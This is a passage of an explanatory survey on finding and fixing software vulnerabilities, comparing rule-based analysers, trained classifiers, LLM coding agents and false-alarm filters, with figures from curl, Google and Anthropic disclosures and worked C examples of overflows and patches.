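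Memory leaks, in which a program obtains memory and never releases it, cause the same difficulty. One function in the Linux kernel obtained a message buffer through `nlmsg_new`, one of the kernel's own allocation functions, and returned early without releasing it. A rule that lists only the standard allocators cannot match that code. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested CodeQL on 50 real leaks, and it found 3. When they gave it each project's own functions for obtaining and releasing memory, it found 28. It missed the other 22 largely because its built-in queries focus on memory held in local variables. Once a function stores the memory's address in a larger structure, the queries are written on the assumption that some other code will release it.

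The leaks were part of a set of 265 known flaws of eight types, in C, C++ and Java. CodeQL found 37 of them, missing 86%. Semgrep, which matches patterns in source code, found 7 of the 215 it was suited to. SpotBugs, which checks compiled Java, found 23 of 155, and the Clang Static Analyzer, which executes C and C++ code symbolically, found none of 110. Many of the C flaws came from a few large projects with unusual interfaces, so the tools may do better on a typical project. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Look Here, Then Decide* that earlier tests of C analysers, including one by Lipp and colleagues in 2022, also found "large recall gaps".

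### Classifiers trained on labelled code

A model that learned from examples would spare people from writing the lists. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *VulDeePecker*, present their system as the first to use deep learning for this task. It has four steps:

1. Find every call to a library function, such as `strcpy`.
2. Use ordinary data-flow analysis to collect the lines that affect the call's arguments, wherever they are in the program. The paper calls the result a code gadget.
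3. Convert each gadget into numbers.
4. Pass them to a neural network that reads the gadget both forwards and backwards, because the lines after a call can matter as much as those before it.

For `greet`, the gadget would contain the declaration of `buf`, the `strcpy` line and the lines in the callers that produce `name`. The network replaces the rule about what is dangerous, but a rule-based analysis still selects the network's input.

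The training and test data contained 61,638 gadgets, 17,725 of them flawed, and covered only buffer errors and mistakes in managing resources. On this data, VulDeePecker missed far fewer flaws than rule-based analysers and also beat two tools that search for copies of known flawed code. Those two tools had published miss rates of 18.2% and 38%, but missed 95.1% and 89.8% of flaws here. Miss rates can therefore depend heavily on the test set, and VulDeePecker's developers built this one themselves. The system also found four flaws in three real products, whose vendors had already fixed them without an announcement.

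Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, gave their network a graph of each function instead of a sequence of lines. Such a graph links pieces of code that run one after another or pass data to each other. The network updates the numbers for each piece using those of its neighbours, then combines them into one verdict on the function. Devign therefore replaces the hand-written rules for recognising a flaw. The paper reports average gains of 10.51% in accuracy and 8.68% in F1 over earlier methods. F1 combines precision and recall:

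F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

### How PrimeVul changed the scores

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the data behind such results. Three people reviewed 50 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign's collection and judged only 24% of the labels correct. For BigVul, a collection that many later models used, the figure was 25%. Devign's team had paid for human labelling, but the labellers judged whole code changes, often wrongly, and every function in a change then received the same label.

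Another problem was that some test functions also appeared in the training set, so a model could classify them correctly from memory. These duplicates made up 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set and 18.9% of those in the CVEFixes dataset's test set. Most datasets also split their functions at random, so a model could be trained on newer code and tested on older code.

Ding and colleagues built a dataset, PrimeVul, to remove these faults. It labels a function as vulnerable only if the security fix changed no other function, or if the public record of the vulnerability identifies it. In samples, 86% of the first kind of label and 92% of the second were accurate. PrimeVul also removes copies that differ only in spacing, and it tests models on code newer than their training data. It contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 non-vulnerable ones.

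StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. About 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, so if the test portion has the same mix, a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of about 5.7%, higher than the trained model's. PrimeVul changed the labeling, the handling of duplicates and the use of dates all at once, so the drop doesn't show which of these had inflated the BigVul score most.

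F1 is a doubtful measure here because it weights false alarms and missed flaws equally, although nearly all code is sound. Ding and colleagues propose measuring the share of flaws a detector misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of sound functions. Even that limit would allow up to 1,144 false alarms across PrimeVul.

One difficult test pairs each flawed function with its repaired version. According to *Learning to Focus* (2025), the two versions share at least 80% of their code. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, did no better than random guessing on these pairs.

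### What the classifiers had learned instead

The results on pairs suggest that the models had learned which kinds of function tend to contain flaws, but not how to recognise the flaws themselves. This fits a study cited by De Wachter and colleagues, in which a classifier matched the best language models using only classic code metrics, such as a function's length. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) also reports that models did poorly on projects that were absent from their training data. Some of their skill therefore probably came from familiarity with particular projects.

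A flaw in cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format, shows how little text can separate the two versions. A loop was supposed to continue while it found digits:

```c
pointer[position] >= '0' && pointer[0] <= '9'         /* flawed */
pointer[position] >= '0' && pointer[position] <= '9'  /* fixed  */
```

The flawed line checks the upper limit on the first character on every pass through the loop. If that character is a digit, the loop accepts letters after it and calculates a wrong array index, which can fall outside the array. De Wachter and colleagues gave the flawed and fixed versions to a small language model, which scored them 0.307 and 0.294. Across 71 such pairs in C and C++, the flawed version got the higher score in only 30.

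Adding more pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions to the training data does not necessarily solve the problem. When Nie and colleagues developed VulnLLM-R, they first used only repaired functions as examples of sound code. The model learned shortcuts because a repair often adds just one assertion, so they had to add ordinary functions that had never contained a flaw.

Some of the failures come from how the tests posed the question, and a better model would not prevent them. Most of these tests gave the model a single function and required a verdict, but the answer often depends on callers that the model could not see, as with `greet`.

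### Language models that supply missing rules

Early tests of general language models were also discouraging. They include the GPT-4 result and a 2024 study by Ullah and colleagues, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. One response was to give the model the smaller job of completing the analyser's lists.

IRIS, a research system for Java, uses a language model to extend CodeQL's rules. It lists every function that a project defines or imports, and the model marks which ones could be sources or sinks. The model could probably infer from the name and surrounding code that a function like `conn_text` returns data from the network. IRIS inserts the model's answers into CodeQL queries, CodeQL traces the paths, and the model reviews each path that CodeQL reports.

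Li, Jiang and colleagues tested IRIS on 105 of their Java flaws, which let an attacker reach forbidden files or inject commands, scripts or code. CodeQL alone found 17. IRIS found 43 with GPT-4 and 33 with the much newer GPT-5.4, which made it more selective and cut its warnings from 801 to 443. Wrong entries in the lists can cause many false alarms, as happened when IRIS marked `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in a table, as a sink.

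Listing every function first seems to matter. The LLMDFA system instead shows a model a few examples and has it predict a project's sources and sinks. The predictions resembled the examples more than the project, and LLMDFA found at most 1 of 39 flaws.

### Agents that read whole projects

General coding agents do without the lists and replace the rules entirely. Li, Jiang and colleagues told OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) what type of flaw to look for and let them search the project's files. The table compares the agents with the rule-based tools and IRIS, first on the known flaws and then on the current code of 24 projects or parts of projects. The last column is calculated from the study's false-alarm rates.

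| Tool | Known C and C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | Real flaws among warnings checked in current code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 28 of 131 |
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 35 of 44 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | not applicable | 33 of 105 | 57 of 268 |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 125 of 829 |
| SpotBugs | not applicable | 23 of 155 | 87 of 631 |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 24 of 369 |
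| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | not applicable | 50 of 345 |

The agents found four to five times as many known flaws as CodeQL. Their models may have been trained on public descriptions of those flaws, although the researchers read the agents' session logs and saw no sign that the agents relied on those descriptions. Each agent ran only once, so the study doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

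On current code, about 80% of Codex's warnings were real, compared with 15% of CodeQL's, but the CodeQL warnings that were checked contained more real flaws in total (125). Of those flaws, 72 were in gpac, a multimedia program, where CodeQL reported thousands of places that use a returned pointer without checking whether it is null. Most of those places were safe because the functions they call never return null.

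Codex also decided which warnings were real, including its own. People checked a sample of 621 of these decisions and agreed with 94%. The sample included up to five real and five false warnings for each tool and project. Codex never reported more than six warnings per project, so people could have checked all of its own. Judging its own warnings is therefore unlikely to explain Codex's result.

The agents' main weakness was large files. The leak involving `nlmsg_new` was in a file of more than 17,000 lines, and both agents searched it for likely function names but didn't identify `nlmsg_new`. When the researchers supplied the names of each project's memory functions, Codex found 45 of the 50 leaks, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. Not knowing these functions therefore limits agents too, but much less than it limits CodeQL.

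VulnLLM-R uses CodeQL to map which functions call which, but a learned model replaces the rules that judge whether code is vulnerable. For each function that a harness can reach, the system gives the model the code along three randomly chosen call paths leading to it, and the model can request any other function by name. The model has 7 billion parameters, so it can run on one graphics processor.

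Nie and colleagues tested VulnLLM-R, CodeQL and fuzzers on five projects that DARPA had modified for the AI Cyber Challenge. VulnLLM-R found more flaws than the fuzzers or CodeQL, which found two, and it finished each project within an hour. The fuzzers had 24 hours per harness but ran on only one processor core, far fewer than Zhang and colleagues' baseline used.

The test also gave credit too easily, because a tool succeeded if it flagged any function that the official fix had changed. In the same setup, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions in FreeRDP. If a fix changed two functions, random flagging at that rate would hit at least one of them about 80% of the time. VulnLLM-R raised fewer false alarms than the larger models, so its correct flags are less likely to be due to chance. The larger models found more vulnerabilities in the web server Nginx, but sometimes without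 being given the code that would explain the flaw, so they may have relied on training data about Nginx. Training data is less likely to explain the 15 zero-days that VulnLLM-R found in current versions of five other projects.

### Small models that rank what the rules find

Running an agent over thousands of projects is expensive. De Wachter and colleagues at Cyrex and Deus Rex tried a cheaper combination in late 2026. Their model, Intern-Decision-4B, has about 4 billion parameters. It receives a function and a question, such as whether the code handles untrusted data, and returns a score for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

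The model is a weak detector. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen flawed function above a randomly chosen sound one, was 0.73 against unrelated sound functions but 0.56 against repaired versions of flawed ones. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. With a cutoff score of 0.5, the model caught 15% of the flawed functions and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones.

The system therefore keeps all its hand-written rules for choosing candidates and uses the model mainly to rank them. One set of rules searches a project's history for security fixes that added a check in one place but left a similar operation unchecked elsewhere. Another looks for risky code patterns, such as a fixed-size buffer that receives data whose length depends on the input. The model scores each candidate, and stronger agents and people start reading from the top of the list.

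A test on 75 published flaws separates the two contributions:

| Stage | Flaws remaining, of 75 |
|---|---|
| The rules flagged the right function | 29 |
| The function survived the limit on candidates per project | 18 |
| The model placed it in the project's top 25 | 16 |
| A random order would have placed it in the top 25 | about 11 |

The rules missed far more flaws than the model did, partly because they target certain kinds of memory write. They flagged 18 of 41 out-of-bounds writes but only 2 of 8 uses of freed memory. The model's ordering caught about five more flaws than a random ordering would have.

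In its main search, the system scanned more than 4,000 projects, and the team confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws, each with a reproducible crash. In lists that contained a confirmed flaw, the model put 7.5 times as many confirmed flaws in the top 10 as a random order would have. De Wachter and colleagues call this an upper bound, because reviewers read the lists in the model's order and so had more chance to confirm what it ranked highly. The search ran on three desktop machines, but the paper doesn't include the cost of the stronger agents that checked the candidates.

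### Flaws that cause no crash

A missing permission check is a different kind of problem. This function returns a stored file to whoever asks for it:

```python
def download(user, file_id):
    record = files.get(file_id)
    return record.contents
```

If files are private, the code should compare `record.owner` with `user` before returning a file. Without that check, anyone who guesses a valid `file_id` can read another person's file, and this doesn't cause a crash that a fuzzer could detect. A source-to-sink rule can't detect the flaw either, because `file_id` passes from the request to the look-up in the same way with or without the check.

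A project's developers could write a rule that requires an ownership check with every call to `files.get`. The rule would raise false alarms wherever files are meant to be public, and a general list of rules can't include it because function names and ways of granting access differ between projects.

A language model can use weaker clues. For example, if the functions that rename and delete files both check the owner, it can flag a `download` function that doesn't. This is still a guess about what the developers wanted, since a download link may be intended for sharing. A tester can log in as one user and request another's file to see whether the program allows it, but somebody has to decide whether it should.

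Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says such flaws are common. Network World reports that the company's NOVA system used several large models to find 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Only 8% were suited to fuzzing, and in Python up to 60% involved broken authorization or access control.

A vendor announced these figures alongside a firewall product meant to protect against newly found flaws. The figures also depend on which programs the vendor searched, because memory corruption is rare in languages such as Python and PHP. The other 92% include flaws that rules can find, such as code injection in JavaScript and path traversal in Go, which source-to-sink analysis was designed to detect.

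The university study by Li, Jiang and colleagues provides a partial independent check. Of the 105 Java flaws in the test of IRIS, which usually cause no crash, Claude Code found 82, Codex 60 and CodeQL 17. This supports the claim that models find many such flaws that standard rules miss. But none of the study's eight flaw types is a missing permission check, so it can't confirm the company's figures for authorization. De Wachter and colleagues also excluded authorization from their search. They tried their ranking method on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Real exploits of these programs usually involve several functions, and all 61 candidates were false alarms.

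### Where fixed rules keep an advantage

A rule-based tool gives the same warnings whenever it runs the same rules on the same code, so a team that runs it on every change can treat a new warning as a result of the change. Language models are less consistent, as Park and Yun found when their agents repeated earlier searches. Different models also find different flaws. In a test by Palo Alto Networks, one model found 235 flaws, 185 of them unique to it.

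Tools that apply simple rules are also much faster. Semgrep averaged 38 seconds per project in the project-scale study. In a test by De Wachter and colleagues, Opengrep, a close relative of Semgrep, scanned the encryption library OpenSSL in about half a minute, while their ranking system took about five and a half minutes. But Opengrep's output wasn't useful, because 468 of its 554 warnings came from one rule about clearing memory. CodeQL, which does deeper analysis, has no clear speed advantage over agents. It averaged 21 minutes per project, compared with 15 for Codex and 13 for Claude Code.

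The agents were quick because they skipped most of the code. The projects averaged just over a million lines, and Codex read about 2 million tokens for each, or fewer than two per line. Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project, or about $5 per million lines, and Claude Code cost about $9 per million lines. Rule-based tools have no such charge. The agents' costs also covered a search for only one type of flaw in each project, while one run of a static analyser can check for many.

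Rules are most useful when a team already knows the pattern it wants to find. Once `nlmsg_new` is on the list, the analyser examines every call to it, even in a file of 17,000 lines. The agents often didn't examine every relevant call. Codex missed 44 known C and C++ flaws, and Claude Code missed 45. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute 40 of each agent's misses to two causes: the agent did not recognise a relevant function, or it recognised the function but didn't examine the call that mattered.

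In principle, a model could write a rule once and an analyser could apply it everywhere. KNighter uses a model to turn an old security fix in C code into a new checker for the Clang Static Analyzer. Checkers made from 18 fixes found none of the 110 known flaws, because most didn't include the right functions and others described the pattern too narrowly. In the current code of Linux's network drivers, the checkers written by the older model, o3-mini, gave 48 warnings, of which 9 were real, and those written by GPT-5.4 gave 265, of which 12 were real.

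## Sorting real reports from false ones

Of those 265 warnings, 12 were real and 253 were false alarms. Vulnerable code is rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms, and a person or a tool has to pick out the real reports.

### The arithmetic of rare flaws

Suppose a project has 100,000 functions, of which 500 are vulnerable. A detector with a recall of 90% reports 450 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 99,500 sound functions, it adds 4,975 false alarms, and its precision is

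450 ÷ (450 + 4,975) ≈ 8.3%.

A confirmation step that keeps 80% of the real reports and 1% of the false ones would leave 360 real reports and about 50 false ones, raising precision to about 88%. Recall would fall to 72%, because the step discards 90 real reports. If a maintainer needs half an hour per report, the unconfirmed list would take about 2,700 hours to review, or six hours for each real flaw. The confirmed list would take about 205 hours, or 34 minutes for each real flaw.

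The same sum works for any number of steps:

(real ÷ false) after = (real ÷ false) before × (share of real kept ÷ share of false kept)

The detector multiplies the ratio of vulnerable to safe functions by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and the confirmation step multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.01 = 80. The starting ratio depends on the code. If only 50 of the 100,000 functions were vulnerable, the same two steps would produce 36 real reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 42%. The same tool can therefore have higher precision on a neglected project than on a well-tested one.

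The 1% has to hold for the false alarms the detector actually raises. The detector has already mistaken these for real vulnerabilities, and a second analysis that works the same way may make the same mistake.

### Running the program

The strongest way to confirm a reported memory error is to replay the crash under a sanitizer. Few false reports pass this test if the harness calls the code as a real program would. A report of a real bug can still fail if the tester can't recreate the right timing or environment.

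Replaying also doesn't establish whether the misbehaviour is a security problem. A program that crashes only when its own user gives it absurd settings has a bug, but it may not have a vulnerability.

### Hand-written filters and severity rules

A rule can discard reports, or code that isn't worth examining, before anyone runs anything. The system described in *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) first parses a project and keeps only the functions that outside input can reach. Across eight open-source projects, this rule cut 64,132 functions to 2,281. Korda and Evron estimate that it reduced their total bill from about $23,700 to $1,461.

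The rule gives the same answer every time, but if its list of entry points omits one, the search misses every flaw that can be reached only from that entry point. Many of OpenAnt's entry-point patterns describe web applications. In OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that other programs call, the rule removed 14,842 of 15,232 functions, and nobody measured how many flaws those functions contained.

Severity rules sort reports by the harm a flaw could do. The maintainers of curl, the download tool, grade each vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical, often by comparing it with past cases. In 2026 they began to reject more reports of flaws that need a combination of options no real application would use. Such a rule saves work only if people apply it consistently, and it requires maintainers to guess how other people use the software.

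### A language model as the judge

A language model can read a warning and the surrounding code and decide whether to dismiss the warning. Dismissing a warning is a stronger claim than confirming one, because a single input that triggers the error is enough to confirm it, while a dismissal has to hold for every possible input.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested such decisions on 200 static-analysis warnings about Android's kernel drivers. Forty were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. One of the real bugs, in simplified form, looks like this:

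```c
int items[16];

int put(long *v) {
    if (v[0] > 16) return -1;
    int n = v[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = v[i];
    return 0;
}
```

The check doesn't always keep the loop inside the array, because `v[0]` is a 64-bit number that an attacker chooses and `n` has only 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but it becomes 17 when cut to 32 bits. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had missed this bug.

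The researchers compared their own system, Evident, with two systems in which a model decides whether a warning is real. BugLens, an earlier filtering system, retrieves relevant code for the model and asks for a verdict. The coding agent Codex could search the entire kernel source. In Evident, the model only writes a harness that sets up the driver's data. The static analyser Frama-C then checks whether the reported error can occur in that harness for any input, and Evident drops the warning only if Frama-C rules the error out.

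A badly written harness could still hide the bug. If the model wrote a harness that limited `v[0]` to values between 0 and 16, Frama-C would correctly find no error, because the harness would exclude the dangerous value. Evident therefore lets each such number take any value its type allows. It also checks that the analysis reaches the reported line without skipping steps.

All the systems in the table used GPT-5.5. Before filtering, 20% of the warnings were real. The last column is calculated from the other two.

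| System | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs discarded, of 40 | Real share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 41% |

Each system roughly doubled the precision, but those that let the model decide lost between 28% and 45% of the real bugs. Overall accuracy doesn't show this loss because it counts a discarded bug and a surviving false alarm as equal errors. That equal weighting is why BugLens ranked first on accuracy, with 76.5%, and Evident last, with 71%.

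With three other language models, Evident again kept all 40 bugs, while BugLens discarded between 4 and 17. The researchers also gave Frama-C's results to GPT-5.5 and let it make the final decision. It discarded four bugs, three of them because it made mistakes about C's integer arithmetic, and it removed four fewer false alarms than Frama-C had.

Codex looked much better in the project-scale study, where people agreed with 94% of its verdicts. Reports about kernel drivers are probably harder to judge, because whether they are real depends heavily on the surrounding kernel code.

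Evident's perfect record covers only 40 bugs, 39 of which came from one detector. A filter that discards 7% of bugs on average would still keep all 40 about one time in 18. Li, Zhou and colleagues also debugged Evident's checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. Checking each warning takes only about $0.50 in model use and ten minutes of computing.

None of these filters comes near the factor of 80 in the imaginary project. Evident kept every real bug and 36% of the false alarms, a factor of 2.8, and BugLens reached 3.2. At Evident's rates, the imaginary detector's 5,425 reports would shrink to about 2,250, of which 450 (20%) would be real, so somebody would still have to run the program to confirm most of the list.

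### A model told to refute the first finding

OpenAnt has its reviewing model play an attacker rather than a judge. The attacker has a browser but no administrator's password and no access to the server. The model must try several attacks and record what stops each one. OpenAnt keeps the finding only if an attack would harm someone other than the attacker.

In the eight projects, the detection stage flagged 376 pieces of code, and 190 findings remained after the simulated attacks. Another model then wrote an exploit for each of these and ran it in an isolated container. The exploit worked in 144 cases (76%), failed or met a defence in 14, and ended in an error or an unclear result in 32. The whole evaluation cost about $10 per working exploit.

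Running an exploit can confirm flaws that never crash a program. Of the 190 remaining findings, 29 were missing authorization checks or similar faults, and the exploits for 21 of those worked. But the model that wrote each exploit also wrote the test of whether it worked. OpenAI added an independent check to its Linux search after some of its agents' exploits turned out to use the wrong flaw. Korda and Evron evaluated their own system and report no verdicts from the projects' maintainers.

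The evaluation is even less informative about recall, because nobody checked how many of the discarded findings were real. Claude Opus 4 both produced the findings and tried to refute them, so it could repeat its own mistakes. The choice of simulated attacker also affects which findings are discarded. In OpenSSL, the simulated attacks reduced 28 findings to 3. Someone attacking a cryptographic library may send it a malformed certificate or a raw network message, which a browser user can't easily do, so some of the other 25 may have been real.

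### What curl's maintainers received

Earlier in 2026, curl ended the programme that paid people for reporting flaws. According to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, curl's developers said the money attracted poorly researched and sometimes invented reports, including many written with AI. When someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, the maintainer has to do all the work of checking whether the flaw is real.

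The reports then changed. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March. By the autumn he wrote that invented reports had practically vanished. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all made with some help from AI. Most were accurate but far too long, and many included an input that reproduced the problem.

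ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Mythos Identifies Low-Severity Vulnerability in cURL* (2026) reports that the model's five findings were one low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) stressed that it had found only one vulnerability. In a passage quoted by bubbles.town, he concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence of a clear advance over earlier tools.

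This was one scan of one project that many tools had already searched, so a low yield was to be expected. But by November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and many of those were presumably in the code when Mythos scanned it in the spring. His verdict therefore holds up fairly well, at least for curl.

Accurate reports were a heavier burden than invented ones. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, as Stenberg recounts in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). From 26 October they required people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that more volunteers could help assess them. The project accepted the risk that attackers could read about those flaws before a fixed version was out.

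In early November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects that sign up. Each came with a reproducer. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the wrong report would have replaced correct code with a version that had the flaw the report described. Otherwise the scanner was good at finding things to fix, with a precision of 91% if any real problem counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its reports, compared with about 43% of those curl had received earlier in the year. Curl's stricter rules explain part of that difference, but Stenberg also thinks models label bugs as vulnerabilities too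 readily, a mistake he says human reporters make too.

Curl's record also shows that a crash test would cover few vulnerabilities. Stenberg attributes only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, and a memory sanitizer would probably miss most of the other 67.

### Google's suspended rewards and the problem of duplicates

Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026 and plans to reconsider it in early 2027. TechRadar attributes the decision to a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated.

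That seems to contradict curl's experience of accurate reports. The difference may be that Google was still paying for reports and curl no longer was. Some of the "irrelevant" reports may also have described real bugs that the programme didn't cover. There is little evidence yet for either explanation.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained about another kind of useless report, the duplicate. Researchers using the same AI tools kept sending the kernel's security list flaws that others had already reported or fixed, and he called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Duplicates pass every confirmation test because the flaws are real, so they would count as successes in the base-rate calculation even though they only create work for the maintainer.

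### Anthropic's disclosure figures

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) is the best public record of a large search. The widely quoted June figures of 23,019 findings and 97 patches date from 22 May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026). The table lists them beside the counts for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
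|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspicion that a model produced, so 37,966 is not a count of vulnerabilities. The 94% applies only to the sixth of the candidates that the firms had reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the unreviewed candidates may well contain more false alarms. Its definition of "valid" also includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Curl's verdicts on the scanner's reports show how many of these a list of findings can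 contain, although nearly all of those flaws were minor and a list of severe findings would probably contain fewer.

Nearly two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Three of the totals were higher in October. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later stopped counting many reported findings after discovering they were duplicates of its other findings.

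The share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, but a slow one. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings that hadn't reached maintainers, though some may be duplicates. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace, and The Decoder reports that several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

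Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, for findings it can't yet describe in public. Once the details are public, outsiders can use the hash to check that the company hasn't altered them. In June, the Atlantic Council counted 27 of 1,611 entries with their details revealed, so outsiders still couldn't check most of the record.

### How serious the confirmed flaws are

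Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises a study by Google's threat-intelligence group of the severity of flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found could let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. If those ratings cover every flaw, about 3% of each group ranked above medium, so the groups differ in how they split between low and medium risk.

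The researchers think the difference largely reflects where people pointed the tools. Security teams tend to point AI agents at infrastructure and the code that guards important privileges, where almost any flaw is serious. The reports to curl came from a general scan of one project and were nearly all minor. Google's count is also incomplete, because the public catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix such flaws without adding an entry.

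Google observed exploitation of one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others in the first half of the year (CyberScoop, *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, 2026). Because exploitation is so rare, a maintainer who wants to fix the dangerous flaws first faces another base-rate problem.

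## Writing a patch and checking that it is right

By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Tools that also write the fix could shorten that backlog, but a fix saves no time if the maintainer has to work it out again from scratch. Most of the difficulty is in telling a correct patch from one that only looks correct.

### Two patches for one overflow

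This function prints the names in a message. Each name starts with a byte that gives its length. An earlier function has checked that every name lies entirely inside the message.

```c
void list_names(const uint8_t *p, const uint8_t *end) {
    char buf[24];
    while (p < end) {
        size_t len = *p++;
        memcpy(buf, p, len);
        buf[len] = '\0';
        printf("%s\n", buf);
        p += len;
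    }
}
```

As in `greet`, a name of 24 letters or more overflows `buf`. One possible patch returns early, with a single new line before the copy:

```c
if (len >= sizeof buf) return;
```

Another replaces the copy and the line after it with a bounds check that keeps as much of the name as fits:

```c
size_t keep = len < sizeof buf ? len : sizeof buf - 1;
memcpy(buf, p, keep);
buf[keep] = '\0';
```

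Suppose a message contains "Ana", a 30-letter name and "Bo". With the early return, the program prints "Ana" and stops, so it omits "Bo" even though that name is valid. With the bounds check, it prints all three names and shortens the second, as the developers of this imaginary program want. The proof of vulnerability is a message with a single 30-letter name.

| Check, in order | Early return | Bounds check |
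|---|---|---|
| Build | Passes | Passes |
| Replay of the proof | Passes | Passes |
| The project's existing tests | Passes | Passes |
| Further fuzzing with a sanitizer | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison with the developers' fix | Fails on the three-name message | Passes |
| Human review | Fails, if the reviewer thinks of Bo | Passes |

The existing tests miss the fault because they use only short names. A test with a long name would probably have exposed the overflow before anyone attacked it. Fuzzing also misses the fault, because the early return prevents every overflow. Fuzzing does catch a different mistake, such as `if (len == 30) return;`, which blocks the proof but not a name of 31 letters.

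Comparing the patched program with the developers' own fix reveals the early return if the comparison includes a message with a long name. But a newly found flaw has no such fix yet. Comparing the patched program with the old one doesn't help, because the early return changes the result only for messages that made the old program overflow. Only a human reviewer could then notice the missing names.

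### Repair by search

Rule-based repair usually finds the lines most likely to be at fault, changes them, and keeps a change that passes the tests. GenProg, the best-known early system, chooses its changes by an evolutionary search:

1. It runs the project's tests and gives most weight to lines that the failing tests execute and the passing tests don't.
2. It makes many copies of the program and edits each one at a suspicious line, by deleting a statement or inserting one from elsewhere in the same program.
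3. It runs the tests on every copy, keeps the copies that pass the most tests, and combines and edits those again.
4. It stops when a copy passes every test.

GenProg can't write a statement that the program doesn't already contain. It relies on a programmer having written the missing check somewhere else.

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in C programs, for about $8 each in computing time. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined those patches and the patches of two similar systems. They found errors in the test scripts that had led the systems to accept some patches that failed the tests, according to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019). *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) reports that with the scripts corrected, GenProg had a correct patch for 2 of the 105 cases and a plausible but incorrect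 one for 16 more. Some of the 105 were changes of functionality rather than bugs, which made the test harder, but the number of correct patches is still very low.

Most of the plausible patches, including all the correct ones, amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, which only deletes functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the three systems it was compared with. A patch can pass the tests by removing a feature that no test exercises.

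One response was to strengthen the tests by generating new inputs to expose wrong patches. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) lists several tools that do this, and some later work that instead trains a model to predict whether a patch is correct.

### Repair from a constraint

ExtractFix, which Gao and colleagues published in 2021, was made for security flaws and works from the crash instead of the tests. Applied to `list_names`, the method would go roughly as follows:

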